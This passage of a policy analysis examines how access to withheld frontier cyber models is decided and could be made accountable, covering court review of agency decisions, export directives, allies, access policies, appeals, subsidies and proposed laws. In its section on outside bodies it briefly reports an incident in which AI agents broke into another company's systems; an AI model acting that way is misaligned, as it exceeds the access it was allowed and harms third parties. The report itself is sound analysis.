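A US lab can turn down an applicant without explaining why, but a federal agency often cannot. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. The agency then has to show the evidence it relied on and give a sensible explanation. A ten-person testing firm could win such a case without defining a market or proving that anyone had a monopoly.

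The firm could also use the Freedom of Information Act to request the agency's records, which it cannot do with a lab. The agency could withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, but it might have to release its general criteria. If the firm won in court, it would usually get a new decision from the agency, not damages or immediate access. It could not sue the agency under the Sherman Act, which does not apply to the federal government.

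The firm would first have to prove that an agency made the decision. If officials merely advised a lab, a court might find no final agency action to review. The White House's statement that decisions rest with the companies would help the government argue this. The lab might tell the firm that it was following official advice, so the lab and the government could each blame the other. The Administrative Procedure Act also doesn't cover decisions by the president, and it may not cover those of close White House advisers.

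Export controls are even harder to challenge. Congress exempted them from most court review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so customers who lost Fable 5 in June could not simply argue that the directive was arbitrary. They could still bring constitutional claims, but not claims under the executive order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

A company that loses access has a better constitutional argument than one that never had it. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farm projects it had bought near a US naval site. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond, because it already owned the projects. A rejected applicant for model access has no property at stake. A partner with a contract for access would fall somewhere between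 the owner and the applicant.

### Allies and other countries

In February 2026 the US government encouraged other countries to depend more on American AI. At the India AI Impact Summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios invited them to build with parts of the "American AI stack", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The announcement defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology". But a customer that reaches a model through an American company's servers owns very little of the technology, as foreign users of Fable 5 learned four months later.

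Some allies did get access. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries and reportedly included NATO, and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. But none of this secured lasting access for allied countries, and British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

The directive's focus on nationality was a crude way to reduce risk. It barred foreign employees whom Anthropic trusted to work on the models, but it did not target American criminals. The government can defend such a rule by arguing that it can investigate and prosecute people more easily at home than abroad, and that it owes its own citizens protection first. But US export rules often give close allies better terms than other countries, while this directive treated a French hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency alike.

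*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wants. G7 leaders met in France soon after the directive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei attended. According to RUSI, the European leaders met Trump and the labs but did not discuss the directive, and the meeting settled nothing about access.

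RUSI expected the shutdown to strengthen demands for models that the United States could not switch off. The European Commission had just proposed measures to build up Europe's own computing infrastructure and AI tools, and a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK planned a British frontier model. Countries with less money may turn to open-weight models, as Singapore's national program has done with Alibaba's Qwen. Their models would be somewhat weaker, but they would be protected from an American cut-off.

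The EU's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI prefers this arrangement to the American one because the powers are published in a statute instead of depending on a classified threshold. But these powers give access to regulators and the experts they appoint, and don't give customers such as European hospitals or security vendors a right to use a model.

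### Are governments better judges than labs?

The best argument for government involvement is that a lab knows too little about its applicants and has a financial interest in whom it chooses. Intelligence agencies may know that a seemingly ordinary contractor works for a foreign spy service, which a lab can't easily discover. A lab may also hesitate to reject a customer that pays well. Elected officials can consider the needs of a rural hospital that brings the lab almost no revenue, and voters can remove officials who choose badly.

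Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement on the directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Blocking a dangerous release is a narrower power than choosing which companies get a model. Knowledge of cyber threats helps officials do both, but it does not help them decide which of two equally secure vendors deserves an early lead.

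The main objection is that officials can reward friends and punish critics. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told Newsday that the June order was "a step in the right direction", but that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

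This history makes the June directive look suspicious, especially since Anthropic says that competing models could find the same flaws. But two weeks later the government limited OpenAI's release too, so it was not restricting only a company it disliked. It treated Anthropic more harshly, giving it an order while making a request of OpenAI, perhaps partly because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. Five Democratic senators cited both cases when they complained of an "unpredictable approach" to AI oversight, according to Fortune.

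Some of the opposition came from Trump's allies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness the day after the directive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). But by the end of the month, Sacks was warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI if access was limited, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported.

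Favouritism can also be less deliberate. RUSI points out that trusted-partner status may be very valuable commercially, and that a lab negotiating alone with the government has little power to resist pressure. It adds that Trump and other officials have favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of one lab would profit from that lab's success while helping to decide who could buy from its competitors.

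Elections are a weak check on government decisions about access while the partner list is secret. The administration could argue that publishing the names would give attackers a list of targets, but Anthropic and OpenAI both named many of their partners in April, and several of those companies now advertise their membership.

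## How could access decisions be made accountable?

Labs could fix many of the problems with their access decisions without a new law. They could explain refusals in writing, let someone outside the company hear appeals, and set a date for reviewing each closed phase. But a lab could drop these promises at any time, so they would work better if the law required them. The laws that researchers and members of Congress proposed in 2026 do not deal well with withheld models, and none would give a rejected applicant a quick answer.

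An access program can go wrong in four main ways. The lab can choose partners unfairly, refuse applicants without explanation, or keep a model exclusive for too long. The lab or its partners can also misuse information that other companies share with them. Each proposed remedy deals with only some of these problems.

### Published access policies

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed that labs write "Responsible Access Policies". Labs' existing safety frameworks set out how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them, but gave no procedure for deciding who should get a risky model. OpenAI's framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define a trusted party.

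Under the proposal, a lab tests what people can do with a model under each style of access, such as chatting with it or retraining it on their own data. It also assesses the goals, skills and resources of each group of users. It then records the risks and benefits in a matrix, and commits in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. An invented matrix for a cyber model might look like this:

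| | Hospital scanning its own code | Testing firm with a good record | Unverified stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of flaws and patches | Low risk, high benefit | Low risk, some benefit | Some risk, since the code may belong to someone else |
| Answers to questions, with safeguards | Low risk, high benefit | Low risk, high benefit | Some risk, unclear benefit |
| Help with writing exploits | High risk if someone steals the account, little benefit | Some risk, high benefit | Very high risk |

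A lab that filled in this matrix in April might have noticed that it could give hospitals a list of flaws long before it could give strangers a tool that writes exploits. Publishing the matrix would also make unfair selection easier to spot, because outsiders could see whether the lab treated similar groups differently.

The labs have adopted only parts of this idea. Anthropic, which publishes more than OpenAI, defines groups of users in its October rules and states what evidence each group must provide. The rules don't explain the risks and benefits behind requirements such as the one-year minimum age for some testing firms, and they let Anthropic withdraw access at its own discretion.

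The main drawback is the time required, since a lab with five styles of access and six groups of users has 30 combinations to assess. The policy also depends on the lab to enforce it. Kembery and Reed warn that a poorly implemented policy could weaken support for legislation without making access decisions any better.

### Reasons and appeals

A lab could tell rejected applicants which condition they failed and let them appeal to a reviewer who did not make the first decision. Anthropic promises neither in its cyber program, so a firm that reapplies may have to guess what to change.

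Appeals would help honest applicants but would also let in some criminals. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 100 of them are criminals. The lab's check catches 90% of the criminals but also rejects 10% of the honest applicants. Before any appeals, the lab therefore turns away 990 honest organisations and lets in 10 criminals.

If everyone the first check rejected appeals, and the second check is equally accurate but makes its mistakes independently, another 891 honest organisations get in, along with 9 of the 90 rejected criminals. Appeals therefore cut wrongful refusals from 990 to 99 but raise the number of criminals with access from 10 to 19.

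That is probably a good trade for a model that blocks most dangerous requests. If the model writes exploits, though, nine more criminals could do a lot of damage, so the lab should make the second check stricter or monitor applicants who win an appeal more closely at first.

Written reasons can also help criminals, because someone who learns that a reviewer spotted a forged certificate may forge a better one. A lab could limit this risk by using a few standard reasons, such as missing evidence or weak login security. If it suspected fraud, it could tell the applicant only that it had a security concern, and give the details to the appeal reviewer.

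### When should a closed phase end?

In April, Anthropic made the wider release of models like Mythos depend on better safeguards, and only Anthropic would decide when those safeguards were good enough. A fixed end date for restricted access would have been easier to plan around, but it might have come before the safeguards were ready.

A fixed date for a public review would avoid both problems. For example, a lab could promise to open applications after 90 days unless it published what was still missing and when it would next review the decision. The lab would then have to justify the delay every three months. This would add little security risk, since a lab that withholds a model has already revealed that it doesn't trust its safeguards.

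Review dates matter less for Mythos now that every approved applicant gets the newest version. They would still be useful for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which users need additional approval to access, and for the next model that a lab gives only to invited partners.

### A body outside the lab

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that "an independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and public organisations might be the best home for such large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. This suggestion was about the security work, not about who should get Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a program that it runs itself.

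An independent body could handle admissions or appeals for several labs. It would have less reason to turn away a lab's competitors because it would not sell a code scanner of its own, and applicants would have to prove their identity only once. But one mistake could shut a firm out of all of those labs' models. If the labs agreed to follow all of the body's refusals, they might also face a group boycott claim. It would be safer for the body to make recommendations and let each lab decide.

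A body that hears appeals against a lab's refusal to grant access would need to see the lab's files. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An appeals body working under such limits could miss the message or note that explained why the lab refused access.

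An appeals body would also need independent funding or strict rules about fees. If labs paid for each appeal and could switch to another reviewer, a body that often ruled against them might lose its income.

### Paying for access

Subsidies help organisations that qualify for a model but can't afford to use it. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets out how the company plans to spend the $1 billion it promised in September. The money covers access, training and technical support, and OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. In the United States, the company gives priority to water systems, power grids, local governments, smaller banks and others with limited security budgets.

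The subsidy partly makes up for the advantage that large companies had in the first programs, but OpenAI still chooses who gets the money. If $1 billion were spread over 200,000 organisations, each would get only $5,000. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak when OpenAI announced the plan. The subsidy could also make recipients dependent on OpenAI. For example, a water utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may have to pay full price once the credits run out.

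In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing's participants, some of which were among the richest companies in the world, and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. The cash was probably worth more per dollar, because it could pay people to check and repair flaws, and a shortage of people was holding up repairs.

A lab could give up some control by letting another organisation distribute the credits. OpenAI already has a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which supports thousands of US public bodies, including hospitals, schools and utilities. The pilot gives a first group of defenders training and access to Daybreak. MS-ISAC probably knows better than OpenAI which of its members most need help.

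### Asking the Justice Department first

Singh thought Glasswing might be an illegal group boycott and recommended asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department would state whether it intended to challenge the project.

The review could cover what information the partners share, how long they have exclusive access and what they may use the model for. It could also check that the partners' working methods do not become an industry standard that keeps newcomers out. It is therefore best suited to limiting exclusivity and the misuse of shared data. It would not help applicants who were refused access, because the companies in the project request the review and the department does not hear appeals from anyone left out.

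A slow review could delay urgent repairs, but the department can move quickly in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used an expedited process to issue several letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment and medicines. Anthropic could also have supplied its first partners in April and asked for a letter covering the later months.

A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit less likely but does not rule one out, and an excluded competitor can still sue. Because the companies need a favourable answer, officials could use the review to press for changes to the partner list that have nothing to do with competition.

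### A supervised centre for sharing flaws

Singh also points to plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would let companies exchange information about security threats under Department of Homeland Security supervision. Similar centres already exist in other sectors.

A centre like this could reduce the misuse of shared data. A Glasswing partner could report a flaw to the centre instead of discussing it in a private group, and the centre would pass the report only to the companies that had to fix the flaw. The centre could also remove details that would reveal a company's future products.

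It would add a step to urgent repairs, and a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. It would also need fair membership rules, as the standards bodies did. Companies outside Glasswing would learn about more flaws but still not have the model that found them.

### Besanson's four duties

Besanson, whose model shows when a lab gains by serving its rivals badly, proposes four duties for powerful AI suppliers:

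1. Give outside developers the same quality of service as the lab's own products. Auditors would test this by sending identical requests through both.
2. Keep records of how AI assistants choose between the lab's own tools and other companies' tools.
3. Offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and do not punish customers for using other labs as well.
4. When withholding a model, publish the reason, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish the technical conditions for a wider release.

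The fourth duty addresses both unfair selection and endless exclusivity. A lab that met all of the duty's conditions would be presumed to have a genuine security reason. Besanson thought Anthropic met them in April because it had published a purpose, included its competitors Google and Microsoft, and promised wider release once it had safeguards. That judgment is too generous, because Anthropic left out smaller security vendors with a comparable need.

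These duties might not have applied to Glasswing. They apply only to suppliers that meet four criteria, one of which measures how widely a supplier's own products compete with its customers'. Besanson gives Anthropic's cyber program 0.30 on this measure, well below the threshold of 0.5. That criterion makes sense for a company like Google, which could favour its own products in many markets. But a lab can unfairly exclude firms from a single market, so the fourth duty should apply to any lab that withholds a model.

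Auditors could check for unfair selection by comparing approval rates. Suppose a lab approves 80% of large applicants and 50% of small ones. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error on that 30-point gap is about 13 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With ten in each group, the margin is about 40 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Similarly, when Goyal and colleagues tested how well auditors can measure whether an AI model treats two groups differently, they found that more data helped more than a closer look inside the model.

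If a lab approves small firms less often than large ones, it may have a good reason, since small firms may have weaker security. An auditor could ask a second reviewer to judge the same applications without seeing the applicants' names or sizes. If the gap in approval rates shrank, the lab would need to explain why its decisions differed from the second reviewer's.

The duty to admit everyone with a comparable need could be dangerous if it applied from the first day, because thousands of users are much harder to supervise than 50. A lab should be allowed to admit qualified applicants in stages, perhaps by lottery, as long as it does not put its investors and business partners first. It is also unclear how much there is to gain, since Besanson's rough estimates of the yearly effect of restricted cyber models range from $5 billion of harm to $5 billion of benefit. This uncertainty supports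 closer oversight more than a ban.

### A law against discrimination

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a law that would forbid AI suppliers from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. They modelled it on the rules for US telephone companies. The law would cover price, speed and "version availability", which could include access to a withheld model. Suppliers could still sell different levels of service if the differences were reasonable.

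Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeated the call in May, after Glasswing had begun, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They wrote about ordinary access to models, using Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf as their main example, and did not discuss withheld models.

Under the draft law, excluded firms would not have to prove that a lab had a monopoly, which is the biggest obstacle they face under antitrust law. Ramzanali and Rajan defend this change by arguing that even a short lead can be harmful. If labs take turns in the lead, each can favour its own products for a few months, and early gains may turn into lasting control of a market. This argument fits a security vendor that lost customers on long contracts in the summer of 2026.

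A small vendor would still have to show that it was similar to one the lab had admitted, and the draft doesn't define "similar". Two vendors that do the same kind of work and have equally good security should count as similar even if one has a hundred times as many customers, but a lab would probably argue that size matters because the larger vendor protects more people.

The draft also forbids a lab from using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. This would help vendors that build products on a lab's model, but it might not protect the product plans they describe when applying for access, because they may not have an app yet.

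Labs would have to publish their policies on refusing service but would not have to give reasons to each applicant. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, suggesting the Federal Trade Commission, another federal agency, state attorneys general or private lawsuits. The right to sue would matter most to a rejected applicant, since an agency might not have time to pursue a single small firm's complaint.

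### What the bills of 2026 would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would regulate the risks of frontier models but not labs' choice of who gets access to them. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would require labs to publish a report on each new frontier model, including any general restrictions on its use, by the time they first supplied the model to outsiders. But if they supplied it confidentially for security reasons, they could delay publication and send the report only to the Commerce Department. The bill sets no time limit on this delay, so a lab could keep a partner program out of public view for as long as the confidentiality lasted.

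Another part of the bill could do more for applicants. Large labs would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. A lab that broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million a day. If a lab put its admission rules in the framework, as Kembery and Reed recommend, those rules would become enforceable, but the risk of a fine would also give it a reason to leave them out.

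The audit rules would also be a good model for an appeals body. They prohibit the lab and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and they prohibit tying the auditor's pay to the result.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict particular people's or groups' access to a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the lab could ask the department for a hearing, so a customer such as ENISA, the EU agency that lost access to Mythos in June, could not. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which could last up to 45 days. A shutdown as short as the one in June could therefore end before the public saw the order.

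This procedure would become the government's only way to limit a model because of such a risk. That could prevent another export directive like June's, unless officials gave a different reason for it. The procedure would do little about informal requests, since a lab that agrees to one is unlikely to sue.

States could also regulate access. As of early August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed new laws for AI developers in Illinois, New York and Virginia. Judging by their titles, these laws concern safety, transparency and outside verification rather than equal access. The FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on disclosing and auditing catastrophic risks. Under the Act, a state could probably still ban unfair discrimination between customers, but it might not be able to make labs disclose the security assessments behind their refusals.

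### Would equal access be safe?

Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts have required innkeepers to accept travellers without discrimination since at least the fourteenth century. That duty, like the one on telephone companies, works because most customers are harmless and one bad customer can do only limited damage. But one criminal with a model that writes exploits could attack thousands of companies. If a lab can be sued for refusing an applicant but not for admitting one, it may accept people it has doubts about.

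Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for security risks, but their draft words the main one badly. It says that nothing in the law requires a lab to protect against malicious activity, when it should say that a lab may refuse access to prevent such activity. Under this wording, a lab would have to argue that each security refusal was a reasonable form of discrimination. The draft also bans labs from favouring partners, whatever the reason, when computing power is scarce. A lab with room for only 50 users might then be unable to start with the companies whose software most needed repair if those companies were its partners.

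Both problems are easy to fix in the text, but deciding how closely a court should check a lab's judgement is harder. Besanson finds that perfectly equal treatment is not the best rule even for ordinary models, because labs would invest less if they could gain nothing from their own products. For withheld models, a court should probably ask whether a refusal was reasonable on the evidence the lab had, not whether the judge would have made the same decision.

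Applicants can also game published rules by preparing the documents a reviewer wants to see. But keeping the rules secret is a weak defence, because a patient criminal can learn them by applying repeatedly, while honest firms waste time guessing. Labs can publish what evidence they require and keep their methods of detecting fraud secret, as banks do. They can also monitor how approved users use the model, which is harder to fake than a certificate.

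### One refused applicant under three systems

Suppose a firm with 12 employees tests clients' systems and sells a code scanner that competes with Anthropic's Claude Security. The firm meets the published conditions for Red Team Access, but a reviewer distrusts the redacted test report in its application. Anthropic rejects the firm without giving a reason and accepts a larger rival with similar evidence.

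The table compares today's terms with two hypothetical alternatives. In one, Anthropic has promised to give written reasons and accepts the decisions of an outside appeals body, which must rule within 30 days. In the other, Congress has passed a non-discrimination law that lets firms sue.

| | Today's terms | Appeals body | Non-discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm learn why? | Anthropic promises no reason | Yes, in writing | Perhaps, from documents in a lawsuit |
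| Who reviews the decision? | Anthropic | An independent reviewer | A court |
| How long does it take? | Three weeks or more | 30 days | Probably a year or more |
| What if the report was genuine? | The same mistake may happen again | The firm shows the full report and probably gets in | The firm may win, but late |
| What if Anthropic was protecting its scanner? | Probably nobody finds out | The reviewer may notice | The refusal is illegal if the firm can prove the motive |
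| What if the report was forged? | The firm can try again | The reviewer may be fooled | The firm risks exposure in court |

The appeals body is the best of the three options for an honest firm that needs the model soon. But Anthropic could stop accepting the body's decisions, most likely when it had the strongest reason to keep a competitor out. A lawsuit would be too slow to save the firm's current contracts, but it could bring damages, and the threat of one might make Anthropic more careful with other applicants.

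Congress could combine the two by requiring labs to give reasons and offer an outside appeal, and letting firms sue only if a lab ignored the result. The 12-person firm would have its answer in a month. If it later sued, a judge would only have to decide whether Anthropic had followed the appeal decision, not whether the firm's report was genuine.
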